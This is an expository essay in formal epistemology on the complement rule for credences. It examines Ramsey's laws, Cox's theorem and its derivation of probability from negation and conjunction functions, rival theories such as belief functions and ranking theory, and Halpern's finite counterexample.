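# Must credence in a claim and its negation sum to one?

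## What does the complement rule say, and what weaker claims does it contain?

Under the complement rule of probability theory, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7, the probability of no rain is 0.3. Many philosophers and statisticians hold that the same rule applies to rational belief, so a person who is 0.7 confident of rain ought to be 0.3 confident of no rain. This version of the rule is part of probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Probabilism is the dominant position in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that builds mathematical models of belief, though it has long had rivals.

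### Propositions, negations and credences

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out the received view, on which a proposition is a set of possibilities. For example, "It will rain tomorrow" is the set of all the ways tomorrow's weather could turn out in which some rain falls, and its negation is the set of all the others. So for any proposition A, the negation ¬A is true exactly when A is false, and together they cover every possibility.

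Everyday opposites are often not negations of each other. "It will be sunny" is not the negation of "It will rain", because tomorrow may be grey and dry. Someone can therefore be 0.5 confident of rain and 0.2 confident of sun without violating the complement rule. Similarly, "It will be dry all day" is not the negation of "It will rain all day".

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), Michael Titelbaum groups credence with ordinary belief, certainty, disbelief and suspended judgment. A person is more confident of A than of B exactly when their credence in A is higher.

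People also hold credences on a supposition. Credence in A given B is a person's credence in A on the supposition that B is true. Someone might have credence 0.7 in rain, but 0.9 in rain given that the barometer falls overnight. The complement rule applies when the supposition stays fixed, so this person's credence in no rain given a falling barometer should be 0.1. Credence in rain given a falling barometer and credence in rain given a steady one need not sum to one, because the suppositions differ.

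### The rule as a consequence of additivity

Textbooks seldom take the complement rule as a starting point. Titelbaum's chapter follows the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and begins from three axioms. No credence is below zero. Every tautology, meaning a proposition that is true in all possible cases, gets credence 1. And credences are additive: when A and B cannot both be true, credence in "A or B" equals credence in A plus credence in B. Writing cr for credence, the rule follows in two lines:

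cr(A) + cr(¬A) = cr(A or ¬A), by additivity, since A and ¬A cannot both be true;

cr(A or ¬A) = 1, since "A or ¬A" is a tautology.

The argument does not use the ban on negative credences. It does assume that "A or ¬A" is always true, which some logicians reject.

### Ramsey's list of laws

The rule has a prominent place in one of the founding documents of the subject. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, set out to show that the laws of probability are a logic of partial belief. Frank Ramsey was a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and he did not publish the essay himself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* records. It reached print in a collection that R. B. Braithwaite edited. In it Ramsey states four "fundamental laws of probable belief":

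1. Degree of belief in p plus degree of belief in not-p equals 1.
2. Degree of belief in p given q plus degree of belief in not-p given q equals 1.
3. Degree of belief in "p and q" equals degree of belief in p times degree of belief in q given p.
4. Degree of belief in "p and q" plus degree of belief in "p and not-q" equals degree of belief in p.

Ramsey lists the complement rule first and its counterpart for suppositions second, and he remarks that both are immediate. This is because of how he defines a degree of belief. Suppose a person has no preference between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that gives a good outcome if it rains and a bad one if it does not. On the person's own scale of value, the bad outcome is 0, the middling one 7 and the good one 10. Ramsey defines the degree of belief in rain as the distance from bad to middling divided by the distance from bad to good,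 which is 7/10. The same gamble gives the degree of belief in no rain, but the good and bad outcomes trade places in the definition. The distance from good to middling is now divided by the distance from good to bad, which gives 3/10. The distances from bad to middling and from middling to good always add up to the distance from bad to good, so the two degrees of belief always sum to one.

The rule follows from this definition without further argument, but the definition is open to dispute. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* divides theories of what the numbers mean into two families: decision-theoretic ones like Ramsey's, which tie belief to choice and preference, and epistemic ones, which rely only on relations among beliefs. Epistemic theorists cannot use Ramsey's definition to establish the rule.

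Ramsey offered his laws as norms for belief, not as psychology. He wrote that logic is concerned "not with what men actually believe, but what they ought to believe". Modern probabilists agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents probability theory as a normative theory and says that it does not accurately describe how human beings behave. If people have credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, a defender of the rule will say that they have made a mistake, much like a mistake in arithmetic.

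As a norm, the rule is also quite undemanding, because it fixes the sum of the two credences but not what each should be. A person with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain satisfies it, and so does a person looking at a black sky with credence 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain. Ramsey accepted this. On his view, people may start with any expectations they like as long as they are consistent, and a different and larger logic covers how well beliefs fit the facts.

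### Three claims inside the rule

The complement rule contains two weaker claims, and it is worth pulling them apart because people who reject the rule do not all reject the same thing. In rising order of strength:

1. The fixing claim: credence in A, by itself, fixes credence in ¬A.
2. The falling claim: the higher the credence in A, the lower the credence in ¬A.
3. The total of one: credence in A and credence in ¬A sum to one.

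The fixing claim amounts to saying that a single negation function S takes credence in any proposition as input and gives credence in its negation as output. If a person has credence 0.7 in rain and also 0.7 in a home win in Saturday's match, they must be exactly as confident that it won't rain as that the home side won't win. This holds even if the evidence behind the two credences is very different in kind and amount.

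Under the falling claim, someone who is more confident of rain than of a home win must be less confident of no rain than of no home win. This entails the fixing claim, given that A and ¬¬A are the same proposition. Suppose someone were equally confident of A and B but more confident of ¬A than of ¬B. The falling claim, applied to ¬A and ¬B, would then require that person to be less confident of A than of B, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally confident of both.

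A person can satisfy the fixing claim and still break the falling claim. Suppose a match has three possible results, and someone has credence 0.2 in a home win, 0.3 in a draw and 0.1 in an away win. They also have credence 0.5 in no home win, 0.6 in no draw and 0.4 in no away win. Each credence in a claim is paired with a single credence in its negation, so a negation function exists. Yet this person is more confident of a draw than of a home win, and also more confident of no draw than of no home win. This combination looks odd, and the falling claim rules it out.

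We can state both of these claims without numbers, in terms of being more, less or equally confident. But the claim that the two credences sum to one makes sense only if there is a scale on which credences can be added. Ramsey noted that we can simply denote full belief in a claim by 1, full belief in its negation by 0, and equal belief in the two by ½. These three assignments fit the complement rule. He thought it much harder to explain what a belief of two-thirds amounts to.

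The physicist R. T. Cox separated the weaker claims from the claim that the two credences sum to one. He tried to derive the laws of probability from more basic requirements on reasoning. One of these, as *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) restates it, is that some nonincreasing function takes the plausibility of A to the plausibility of ¬A. ("Plausibility" is the paper's word for credence, and "nonincreasing" means that the output never rises as the input rises.) This requirement does not fix the sum of the two. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) has a similar first axiom, with the comment that at this stage we know only that some such function must exist. Cox then tried to derive the total of one from this and his other requirements. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* does not assume even a negation function and reaches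 probabilities from other premises.

Critics reject different parts of the rule, and some of the best-known alternatives give up the fixing claim. Dempster and Shafer's belief functions measure how far a person's evidence supports a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Sophia, who has an irregular coin. She has no evidence that it will land heads and none that it will land tails, so both get 0. But she is certain that it will not land on its edge, so "edge" gets 0 and its negation gets 1. A proposition with value 0 can therefore have a negation with value 0, as with heads, or 1, as with edge, so the first value does not fix the second.

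Possibility theory, which Dubois and Prade developed, also gives up the fixing claim. It gives "A or B" the larger of the values of A and B, and it gives "A or ¬A" the value 1, so at least one of A and ¬A must get 1. The other can take any value from 0 to 1, so the two values sum to at least 1. If Sophia knows that a coin is fair, the most natural assignment is 1 to heads and 1 to tails.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory keeps both weaker claims and drops only the requirement that the total be one. It measures belief in A as the degree of disbelief in ¬A minus the degree of disbelief in A. Swapping A and ¬A reverses the sign, so a belief of 3 in rain goes with a belief of −3 in no rain, and the sum is always zero. It is much less clear here than in the other two cases whether the theory seriously disagrees with the complement rule or merely measures belief on a different scale.

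### Why the rule is weaker than additivity

The complement rule follows from additivity but does not imply it. Suppose that, in the match example, someone gives credence 0.2 to each of the three results, 0.8 to each pair of results ("a home win or a draw", and so on), 1 to the claim that one of the three happens, and 0 to the claim that none does. These credences satisfy the complement rule. The negation of any single result is the pair made up of the other two, and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The last two claims are each other's negations, and 1 + 0 = 1. But the credences violate additivity. A home win and a draw cannot both happen, so additivity requires credence in "a home win or a draw" to be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, not 0.8.

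These numbers still form a capacity. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) defines a capacity on a finite set of cases by two conditions. First, the empty claim gets 0 and the claim that covers every case gets 1. Second, if one claim covers every case that another covers, it gets at least as high a number.

They do fail a further condition, convexity, which all belief functions satisfy. Convexity requires credence in "A or B" plus credence in "A and B" to be at least credence in A plus credence in B. Here "no home win" and "no away win" have credence 0.8 each, or 1.6 together. At least one of them must be true, so "A or B" has credence 1. Both are true only if the match is a draw, so "A and B" has credence 0.2. These add up to 1.2, which is less than 1.6.

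If A and B are exclusive, convexity implies that credence in "A or B" is at least the sum of the credences in A and B. Applying convexity to their negations and converting back with the complement rule shows that it is also at most that sum. A convex capacity that obeys the complement rule is therefore additive. Belief functions are convex, so a belief function that obeys the rule for every claim is an ordinary probability function.

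The more usual way to derive additivity from the complement rule uses suppositions. Ramsey proves his fourth law, a form of additivity, from his second, which is the complement rule under a supposition, and his third, the product rule. The product rule is that credence in "A and B" equals credence in A given B times credence in B. *Foundations for conditional probability* (2019) similarly derives the sum rule for exclusive propositions from the complement rule under every supposition, the product rule and a mild positivity condition. If A and B are exclusive, credence in A equals credence in A given "A or B" times credence in "A or B", and likewise for B. Given "A or B", B is true exactly when A is false, so by the complement rule the two conditional credences sum to one. The credences in A and B therefore sum to credence in "A or B".

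In the match example, the plain rule holds, but credences conditional on the away side not winning break it. Credence in a home win is 0.2 and credence in "a home win or a draw" is 0.8, so by the product rule, credence in a home win given that the away side does not win is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Credence in a draw on the same supposition is also 0.25. If the away side does not win, a draw is the negation of a home win, yet the two credences sum to 0.5.

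## How is the rule derived from the idea that the two credences move in opposite directions?

Taken alone, the fixing claim and the falling claim allow many rules besides the complement rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the complement rule pairs credence x in a claim with credence 1 − x in its negation. Someone who instead paired x with (1 − x)/(1 + x) would satisfy both claims but break the complement rule. If their credence in rain were 0.5, their credence in no rain would be 1/3, and if the first rose to 0.6, the second would fall to 0.25.

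The best-known argument against such pairings goes back to Cox's *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), where he hoped to derive the rules of probability from notions that "appeal rather immediately to common sense". Cox's *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961) gives a fuller version. In *Probability Theory* (1995), another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, built an account of scientific reasoning on it. The argument is that someone with the wrong negation function will contradict themselves when they work out credences in claims joined by "and". Only one family of negation functions avoids this, and every member of the family becomes the complement rule after credences are rescaled by a strictly increasing function.

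### Two sides of one question

Cox's case for a negation function starts from the observation that any argument that makes an inference more probable makes the contradictory inference less probable. He thought that even people who define probability as a frequency would accept this, since each past case in which an event happened strengthens the argument that it will happen again, and each case in which it failed to happen strengthens the contrary argument. He therefore took it as an axiom that the probability of an inference on given evidence determines the probability of its contradictory on the same evidence.

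The observation that the two credences move in opposite directions concerns one claim at a time. As evidence for rain comes in, for example, credence in rain rises and credence in no rain falls. The axiom, as Cox uses it, goes further by applying one function to every claim, so it amounts to saying that credence in a claim fixes credence in its negation.

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives two reasons for the stronger claim that credence in A determines credence in ¬A. First, the truth value of A determines the truth value of ¬A in ordinary logic, and it seems natural to extend this to degrees of belief. Second, if credence in ¬A could vary while credence in A stayed the same, one number would not be enough to describe a person's attitude to A, so anyone who represents belief in a claim by a single number has more or less agreed to a negation function.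 Defenders of belief functions, including Philippe Smets, reject both reasons.

Van Horn justifies the function's direction by arguing that if new information makes us more certain that A is true, it should not also make us more certain that A is false.

### The premises

The derivation needs four premises. Every credence in it is relative to the information a person has, which the formulas leave unwritten.

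1. **One number.** Credence in a claim is a single real number. Equivalent propositions get the same number, and tautologies get the highest number.
2. **Negation.** A continuous, decreasing function takes credence in any claim to credence in its negation.
3. **Conjunction.** A continuous function F takes credence in A given B, and credence in B, to credence in "A and B". The result rises when either input rises, unless the other input is the lowest possible credence.
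4. **Range.** The claims and states of information are varied enough for credences to come arbitrarily close to any combination of values.

The first premise implies that, for any two claims, a person is either more confident of one or equally confident of both. Van Horn thinks this is arguably the most fundamental difference between Bayesians and their rivals. He defends it partly on practical grounds, arguing that a single number is the simplest option and that theories with two numbers lack the simple, widely used rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

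Jaynes motivates the third premise by splitting the decision about "A and B" into two steps. First we decide whether B is true. If it is, we then decide whether A is true, using our credence in A given B. If B is false, "A and B" is false whatever we think about A.

Jaynes uses an example to show that the separate credences in A and in B cannot determine credence in their conjunction. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that they have black hair, and reasonably plausible that both are true. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue, and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but extremely implausible that both are true. The separate credences could be the same in the two cases, even though credence in the conjunction is very different.

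Van Horn gives a stricter argument from the negation function. That function is continuous and falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, so at some value a claim and its negation are equally credible. Take a claim A with that value. If the plain credences in two claims were enough to determine the credence in their conjunction, "A and A" would get the same credence as "A and ¬A", since A and ¬A have the same credence. But "A and A" is equivalent to A, so it should get a higher credence than "A and ¬A", which is impossible.

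This does not show that credence in A given B and credence in B are the only inputs. Van Horn considers functions that also take credence in A, or credence in B given A, and he admits that he has no completely compelling reason to exclude them. He keeps the two-input version because the others only add to it, and because he knows of no one who disputes it.

### From "and" to the product rule

The product rule now follows from the fact that "and" is associative, meaning that it makes no difference how we group three claims. Let z be credence in C, let y be credence in B given C, and let x be credence in A given "B and C". We can treat "A and B and C" as A joined to "B and C", which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or we can treat it as "A and B" joined to C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). It is one proposition with one credence, so

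F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians have studied this equation since Niels Henrik Abel's work of 1826. Multiplication and addition both satisfy it. János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing solution F is multiplication on a different scale, meaning that there is an increasing function w for which w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). For example, a person who recorded credences as logarithms would add them to get credence in a conjunction, and a w that undoes the logarithm turns this sum into a product.

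After we rescale credences by w, they obey the product rule, which also fixes the ends of the scale. If A is a tautology, "A and B" is equivalent to B, so credence in B equals credence in A given B times credence in B. Credence in a tautology must therefore be 1.

An impossible claim must get credence 0. Suppose it got 0.01 instead. By the range premise, there could be two claims, the first with credence 0.05 and the second with credence 0.05 given the first. Their conjunction would have credence 0.0025, lower than the impossible claim's.

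The product rule leaves the scale of credences partly open. If credences obey the rule, so do their squares, their square roots and any other positive power, because the power of a product is the product of the powers. Cox points this out before he turns to negation, and it matters again at the end of the derivation.

### Negating twice

From here on, credences are on the rescaled scale from 0 to 1, and S is the negation function on that scale. S is still continuous and decreasing, with S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0.

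If credence in A is x, credence in ¬A is S(x), and credence in ¬¬A is S(S(x)). But ¬¬A is the same proposition as A, so

S(S(x)) = x.

Because of this equation, Van Horn needs to assume only that the function never rises, not that it is continuous and strictly decreasing. If it gave the same output for two different inputs, applying it again to that output would have to return both inputs, which is impossible. The function must therefore be strictly decreasing. It also cannot jump, because every possible credence is the credence of some negation. The outputs therefore cover the same range as the inputs, and a jump would leave a gap in them.

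Double negation alone excludes very little. On a graph, S(S(x)) = x means that the curve is symmetric about the line y = x, and infinitely many falling curves have that property. One is (1 − x)/(1 + x), which takes 0.6 to 0.25 and 0.25 back to 0.6.

### One proposition, two routes

The second equation excludes much more. It comes from calculating the credence in a single proposition in two ways, and Van Horn's version of the argument is the easiest to follow. Let B be the claim that it rains on Saturday, and A the claim that Saturday's match is cancelled. The proposition is "B and ¬A", meaning that it rains and the match goes ahead. Let y be credence in B, and x credence in "A and B". By the product rule, credence in A given B is x/y.

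The first route starts from rain. Credence in ¬A given B is S(x/y), since the negation function applies under a supposition as well as without one. Multiplying by credence in B gives credence in "B and ¬A":

y·S(x/y).

The second route starts from the claim that rain and cancellation do not both happen. Call this claim C. It is the negation of "A and B", so its credence is S(x). If it does not rain, C is certainly true, so "¬B and C" is equivalent to ¬B, which has credence S(y). By the product rule, S(y) equals credence in ¬B given C times S(x), and credence in ¬B given C is therefore S(y)/S(x). Negating under the supposition C, credence in B given C is S(S(y)/S(x)). Finally, "B and C" says that it rains and that rain and cancellation do not both happen, so it is equivalent to "B and ¬A". The product rule gives its credence as

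S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x)).

(Van Horn works with the claim "A or ¬B" where this version has ¬B. Once we suppose C, the two amount to the same thing.) Since both routes end at the same proposition,

y·S(x/y) = S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x)).

Someone who follows the complement rule gets the same credence in rain without cancellation by both routes. Suppose their credence in rain is 0.6 and their credence in cancellation given rain is 1/3, so their credence in both is 0.2. The first route gives 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The second route uses C, the claim that rain and cancellation don't both happen, which has credence 0.8. No rain has credence 0.4 and implies C, so its credence given C is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Rain given C therefore also has credence 0.5, and the second route gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

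The person who uses (1 − x)/(1 + x) fails it. If they have credence 1/2 in rain and 1/2 in cancellation given rain, they have credence 1/4 in both. By the first route, their credence that the match goes ahead given rain is 1/3, so their credence that it rains and the match goes ahead is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. By the second, their credence in C is 3/5 and in no rain is 1/3. Their credence in no rain given C is therefore 5/9, and in rain given C is 2/7, so their credence that it rains and the match goes ahead is 3/5 × 2/7 = 6/35. The two results are about 0.167 and 0.171, so this person has two slightly different credences in one proposition.

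The argument proves the equation only for values of x and y that some pair of claims has. Halpern stresses this limitation in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, and the range premise is meant to overcome it. If there are pairs of claims with values arbitrarily close to every x and y with 0 < x ≤ y < 1, the continuity of S extends the equation to all such x and y.

### Solving the equation

Cox worked with a more symmetrical equation, and Jaynes has a quick way to reach it. Credence in "A and B" is credence in A times credence in B given A, and we can get the second factor by applying S to credence in ¬B given A. Starting from B instead must give the same result. Now suppose that at least one of A and B has to be true. Then "A and ¬B" is equivalent to ¬B, and "B and ¬A" is equivalent to ¬A. If x is credence in A and y is credence in B, the two calculations give

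x·S(S(y)/x) = y·S(S(x)/y).

Halpern shows that this is the same condition as Van Horn's. Replacing x by S(x) throughout and using S(S(x)) = x turns one equation into the other. Setting y = 1 in the symmetrical version gives the double-negation condition, S(S(x)) = x.

To solve it, Cox assumes that S is smooth enough to differentiate twice. Write u for S(x)/y and v for S(y)/x, so that the equation reads y·S(u) = x·S(v). He differentiates it with respect to x, then with respect to y, and then with respect to both. Combining the results, he eliminates x and y and gets an equation with u alone on the left and v alone on the right:

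u·S″(u)·S(u) / [(u·S′(u) − S(u))·S′(u)] = v·S″(v)·S(v) / [(v·S′(v) − S(v))·S′(v)].

(S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives of S.) Since u and v can vary independently, the two sides can be equal only if both equal some constant, c. Writing x for the variable again, we can rearrange this as

S″/S′ = c·(S′/S − 1/x).

Integrating once gives S′ = a·(S/x)^c, where a is a constant. Integrating again, with m standing for 1 − c, gives S^m = a·x^m + b, where b is another constant. Because S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0, m must be positive, b must be 1 and a must be −1. Hence

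x^m + S(x)^m = 1, or S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m).

Whether Cox was entitled to differentiate is disputed. Jaynes thought the assumption was harmless, and wrote that he would have rejected the whole theory as a violation of common sense if the equations had led to functions that we cannot differentiate. *The Cox Theorem* describes Cox's and Jaynes's support for the similar assumption about F as "hand waving". Aczél derived the same solutions without differentiating, so the result does not depend on how the dispute is settled.

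It is easy to check that every member of the family satisfies both conditions. For double negation, raise S(x) to the power m to get 1 − x^m. Subtract that from 1 to get x^m, and take the m-th root to get x. For the two routes, the first gives

y·S(x/y) = y·(1 − x^m/y^m)^(1/m) = (y^m − x^m)^(1/m).

In the second, S(x)^m is 1 − x^m and S(y)^m is 1 − y^m, so

S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x)) = (S(x)^m − S(y)^m)^(1/m) = ((1 − x^m) − (1 − y^m))^(1/m) = (y^m − x^m)^(1/m).

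The two answers agree for every positive m. The complement rule is the case m = 1. When m is greater than 1, credences in an uncertain claim and its negation sum to more than one, and when m is less than 1, they sum to less. If m = 1/2, for instance, someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain also has a credence of 0.25 in no rain.

### A case where the credences sum to 1.4

With m = 2, the negation function is the square root of 1 − x². Someone with credence 0.6 in rain then has credence 0.8 in no rain, because the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8. Suppose they also have credence 0.8 that the match is cancelled given rain, and therefore 0.6 that it goes ahead given rain. The table gives these credences, the ones that follow from them by the product rule, and the square of each.

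| Claim | Credence | Credence squared |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| No rain | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Match cancelled, given rain | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Match goes ahead, given rain | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Rain, and match cancelled | 0.48 | 0.2304 |
| Rain, and match goes ahead | 0.36 | 0.1296 |

In the middle column, the credences in rain and no rain sum to 1.4, and so do the two credences given rain. In the right-hand column, each of these pairs sums to one. The product rule holds in both columns, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. The larger of two credences also has the larger square, so this person is more confident of no rain than of rain in both columns.

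The same rescaling works for any m. If we raise every credence to the power m, x^m + S(x)^m = 1 becomes the complement rule, and the product rule still holds because it holds for all powers. According to Jaynes, m therefore makes no real difference. The premises don't single out one scale, so the new scale is as legitimate as the old one. Cox says that we could leave the power unspecified and that setting it to 1 is a convention. This leaves open whether the total of one is itself only a choice of scale.

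Van Horn reaches the same result in a different order. He starts with the value at which a claim and its negation are equally credible, and chooses the power that turns this value into ½. For m = 2, the value is about 0.707 and the power is 2, since 0.707 squared is about 0.5. He then cites a proof by the mathematician J. B. Paris that S must be 1 − x if it is continuous and strictly decreasing, has S(0) = 1, S(1) = 0 and S(½) = ½, and satisfies the double-negation and two-route equations. Ramsey's assignment of ½ to equal belief is therefore enough to determine the power.

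### From the two rules to additivity

Ramsey had already derived a form of additivity from the complement and product rules, so it needs no new premise here. Cox's explanation is that we can define "or" by means of "not" and "and": "A or B" is true exactly when "¬A and ¬B" is false. Write p for the rescaled credences. Jaynes then applies the two rules in turn and gets a more general formula, which also covers claims that can both be true:

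p(A or B) = 1 − p(¬A and ¬B), by the complement rule;

= 1 − p(¬A) × p(¬B given ¬A), by the product rule;

= 1 − p(¬A) × (1 − p(B given ¬A)), by the complement rule under a supposition;

= p(A) + p(¬A and B), by multiplying out and applying both rules;

= p(A) + p(B) × (1 − p(A given B)), by both rules again;

= p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), by the product rule.

If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero, so credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences. For example, "rain, and match cancelled" and "rain, and match goes ahead" cannot both be true, and it rains exactly when one of them is true. Their rescaled credences in the right-hand column of the table, 0.2304 and 0.1296, add up to 0.36, the rescaled credence in rain. In the middle column, the corresponding credences add up to 0.84, but the credence in rain is 0.6.

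The usual proof starts from Kolmogorov's axioms, which include additivity. Jaynes objected that textbooks introduce additivity as an axiom that looks arbitrary, and he wanted to derive it from requirements of consistency. His derivation relies on the premise that credence in a negation falls as credence in the claim rises, and on the premise about "and", but it assumes nothing about adding credences.

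Van Horn values the theorem because it shows that any system of plausible reasoning not equivalent to probability theory must violate at least one premise. The final rescaling is reversible, so replacing the original numbers with probabilities loses no information. The premises are consistent with one another, because ordinary probability theory satisfies them all. Van Horn concedes that he cannot make a compelling case for every premise, and he thinks the most important disagreement is over whether a single number can fully express a person's uncertainty about a claim.

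## What do continuity, monotonicity and a full range of values contribute?

The proof needs more from the premises about negation and conjunction than the existence of some functions S and F. Both functions must also be continuous and monotonic (never reversing direction), and must apply to a wide range of credences. J. B. Paris published a proof in 1994 that Halpern calls the only correct and rigorous one he knows. Paris remarked that "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost" once all the details are filled in.

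### The negation function

Cox assumed that S is twice differentiable but did not explicitly require it to fall. Van Horn points out that Cox's proof works only if the slope of S is never zero, so S must either rise throughout or fall throughout. Negating a claim twice restores its original credence, so S(S(x)) = x. If S rises and S(x) > x, then S(S(x)) > S(x), so x > S(x), which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out S(x) < x. The only rising function left is S(x) = x, which would give every claim, even a tautology, the same credence as its negation, so S must fall.

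Van Horn needs only the premise that S never increases. Some premise of this kind is necessary, because double negation alone allows odd functions. Let S(x) be 1 − x, except that S(0.2) = 0.7, S(0.3) = 0.8, S(0.7) = 0.2 and S(0.8) = 0.3. Negating twice still returns the original credence, but if someone's credence in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.25, their credence in no rain also rises, from 0.7 to 0.75. The function also jumps, since credence 0.199 in rain goes with 0.801 in no rain, but 0.2 goes with 0.7.

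This function could not have broken just one of the conditions, because continuity and monotonicity imply each other when every number from 0 to 1 can occur as a credence. If a continuous S changed direction, it would take some value twice, which double negation forbids. Van Horn's proof uses the converse, that a monotonic S cannot jump.

Paris showed that when every value can occur, we needn't assume the premise about direction, because we can derive it from the others. The swapped function illustrates why. Suppose someone who uses it has credence 0.5 in rain and 0.4 in cancellation given rain, so their credence in both is 0.2. We can work out their credence that it rains and the match goes ahead by the two routes that gave the main equation for S. The first gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The second starts from the claim that rain and cancellation do not both happen, which has credence 0.7 because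 of the swap. No rain has credence 0.5, so given that claim it has credence 0.5/0.7 = 5/7, and rain has credence 2/7. This route gives 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2. The person's credences are therefore inconsistent, but only because these particular credences can occur together.

### The rule for "and"

The premise about F, the function that gives credence in "A and B", is harder to weaken. Suppose we learn something that makes B more credible, or makes A more credible given B, without making the other less credible. Van Horn thinks "A and B" surely should not become less credible. The theorem needs the stronger condition that "A and B" must become more credible, which many people accept, but he acknowledges that others disagree.

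Suppose that F takes the smaller of its two inputs. Someone with credence 0.3 that it will rain, and 0.5 that the match will be cancelled given rain, then has credence 0.3 that both will happen. If they hear that the drains are blocked, their credence in cancellation given rain may rise to 0.9, but their credence that both will happen stays at 0.3. It has not fallen, so this rule meets the weaker condition.

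The minimum also satisfies the associativity equation, because the smallest of three numbers does not depend on how we group them. But no rescaling can turn it into multiplication. If B has credence 0.6, and A has credence 0.6 given B, the minimum gives "A and B" credence 0.6. If the product rule held on some new scale, the new number for 0.6 would have to equal its own square. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, and a credence of 0.6 represents neither impossibility nor certainty.

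Didier Dubois and Henri Prade constructed a system on a finite set of cases that combines the minimum with S(x) = 1 − x. It obeys the complement rule but is not a form of probability. Cox's assumptions exclude it only because the graph of the minimum has a crease where the two inputs are equal, and it is hard to see why that should make a belief irrational. Strict increase gives a better reason to exclude it, since becoming more confident of cancellation given rain ought to make some difference to credence in rain and cancellation together. According to Van Horn, Paul Snow showed that relaxing both strictness and the premise about negation leaves room for some forms of possibility theory.

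Continuity of F has a simpler motivation. If B becomes very slightly more credible, it would be strange for credence in "A and B" to jump. The proof uses continuity to extend the associativity equation from the credences that actually occur to those in between, which works only if the credences that occur lie close enough together.

### Halpern's counterexample

The argument for the associativity equation, F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), concerns three claims, so it establishes the equation only for values of x, y and z that some three claims have. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) shows that this gap matters, using a system of credences over twelve cases, arranged here in four groups of three. Each case has a weight, and credence in a claim on some supposition is the share of the supposition's weight in cases where the claim is true.

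So far this is ordinary probability. Halpern then makes one change. Whenever the supposition includes the whole fourth group, he moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from the first case in that group to the second. The table gives the credences that matter. (He also multiplies the weights in the four groups by 1, 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸, which does not affect these shares.)

| Group | Weights | First case, given the first two | First two cases, given all three | First case, given all three |
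|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F must map the values in the third and fourth columns to the value in the last. No two rows have the same pair of inputs, so the rows don't conflict, and Halpern proves that a suitable F exists for the whole system. This F is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing wherever neither input is zero. These conditions are at least as strong as those that Cox and his successors imposed.

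But F is not associative. Take x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. By the second row, F(y, z) is 5/19, and by the fourth row, F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19. By the first row, F(x, y) is 3/11, and by the third row, F(3/11, 11/19) is 3/19. The two groupings give different answers. If a rescaling produced the product rule, F would be associative, so no such rescaling exists.

A finite set of cases allows this because no three claims in Halpern's system have these values of x, y and z in succession. The values of x and y occur together in the first group, and those of y and z in the second. So nobody who holds these credences will calculate the credence in one claim in two ways and get different answers.

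The product rule fails here. Additivity still holds, and so does the complement rule, since moving weight from one case to another leaves the total unchanged. But the derivation uses the product rule to reach the complement rule, and it relies on a second equation, for S, that also holds only for credences that occur. Halpern points out that assuming F to be associative everywhere would not solve this second problem. We would also have to assume that the equation for S holds for all numbers, and he sees no natural reason to impose it on credences that nobody has.

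Paris closed both gaps with density, his version of the range premise. Halpern accepts that density makes the theorem true, but he does not find it natural or reasonable. It requires infinitely many claims, so the theorem no longer covers the finite problems that arise in many applications. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) gives the example of a pair of fair dice. With 36 equally likely outcomes, every credence is a fraction whose denominator is at most 36, so no credence lies between 0 and 1/36. The premise also excludes anyone whose beliefs come in a limited number of grades.

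Halpern considered Nir Friedman's conjecture that the theorem holds even on a finite domain if, roughly, no two different claims have the same credence on different suppositions. This condition might help because the counterexample in the table depends on several such coincidences. But the condition would also rule out treating all cases as equally likely, as we do with a fair die.

### Replies to Halpern

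None of the replies disputes Halpern's mathematics. Van Horn argues that a logic of uncertain reasoning should apply to any subject, as ordinary logic does, and that one that worked only for a single problem would be of little value. It should at least cover three unrelated claims with any credences we like. His version of the range premise is slightly weaker, since it allows some credences to be forbidden, for example all the irrational numbers, as long as no whole interval is.

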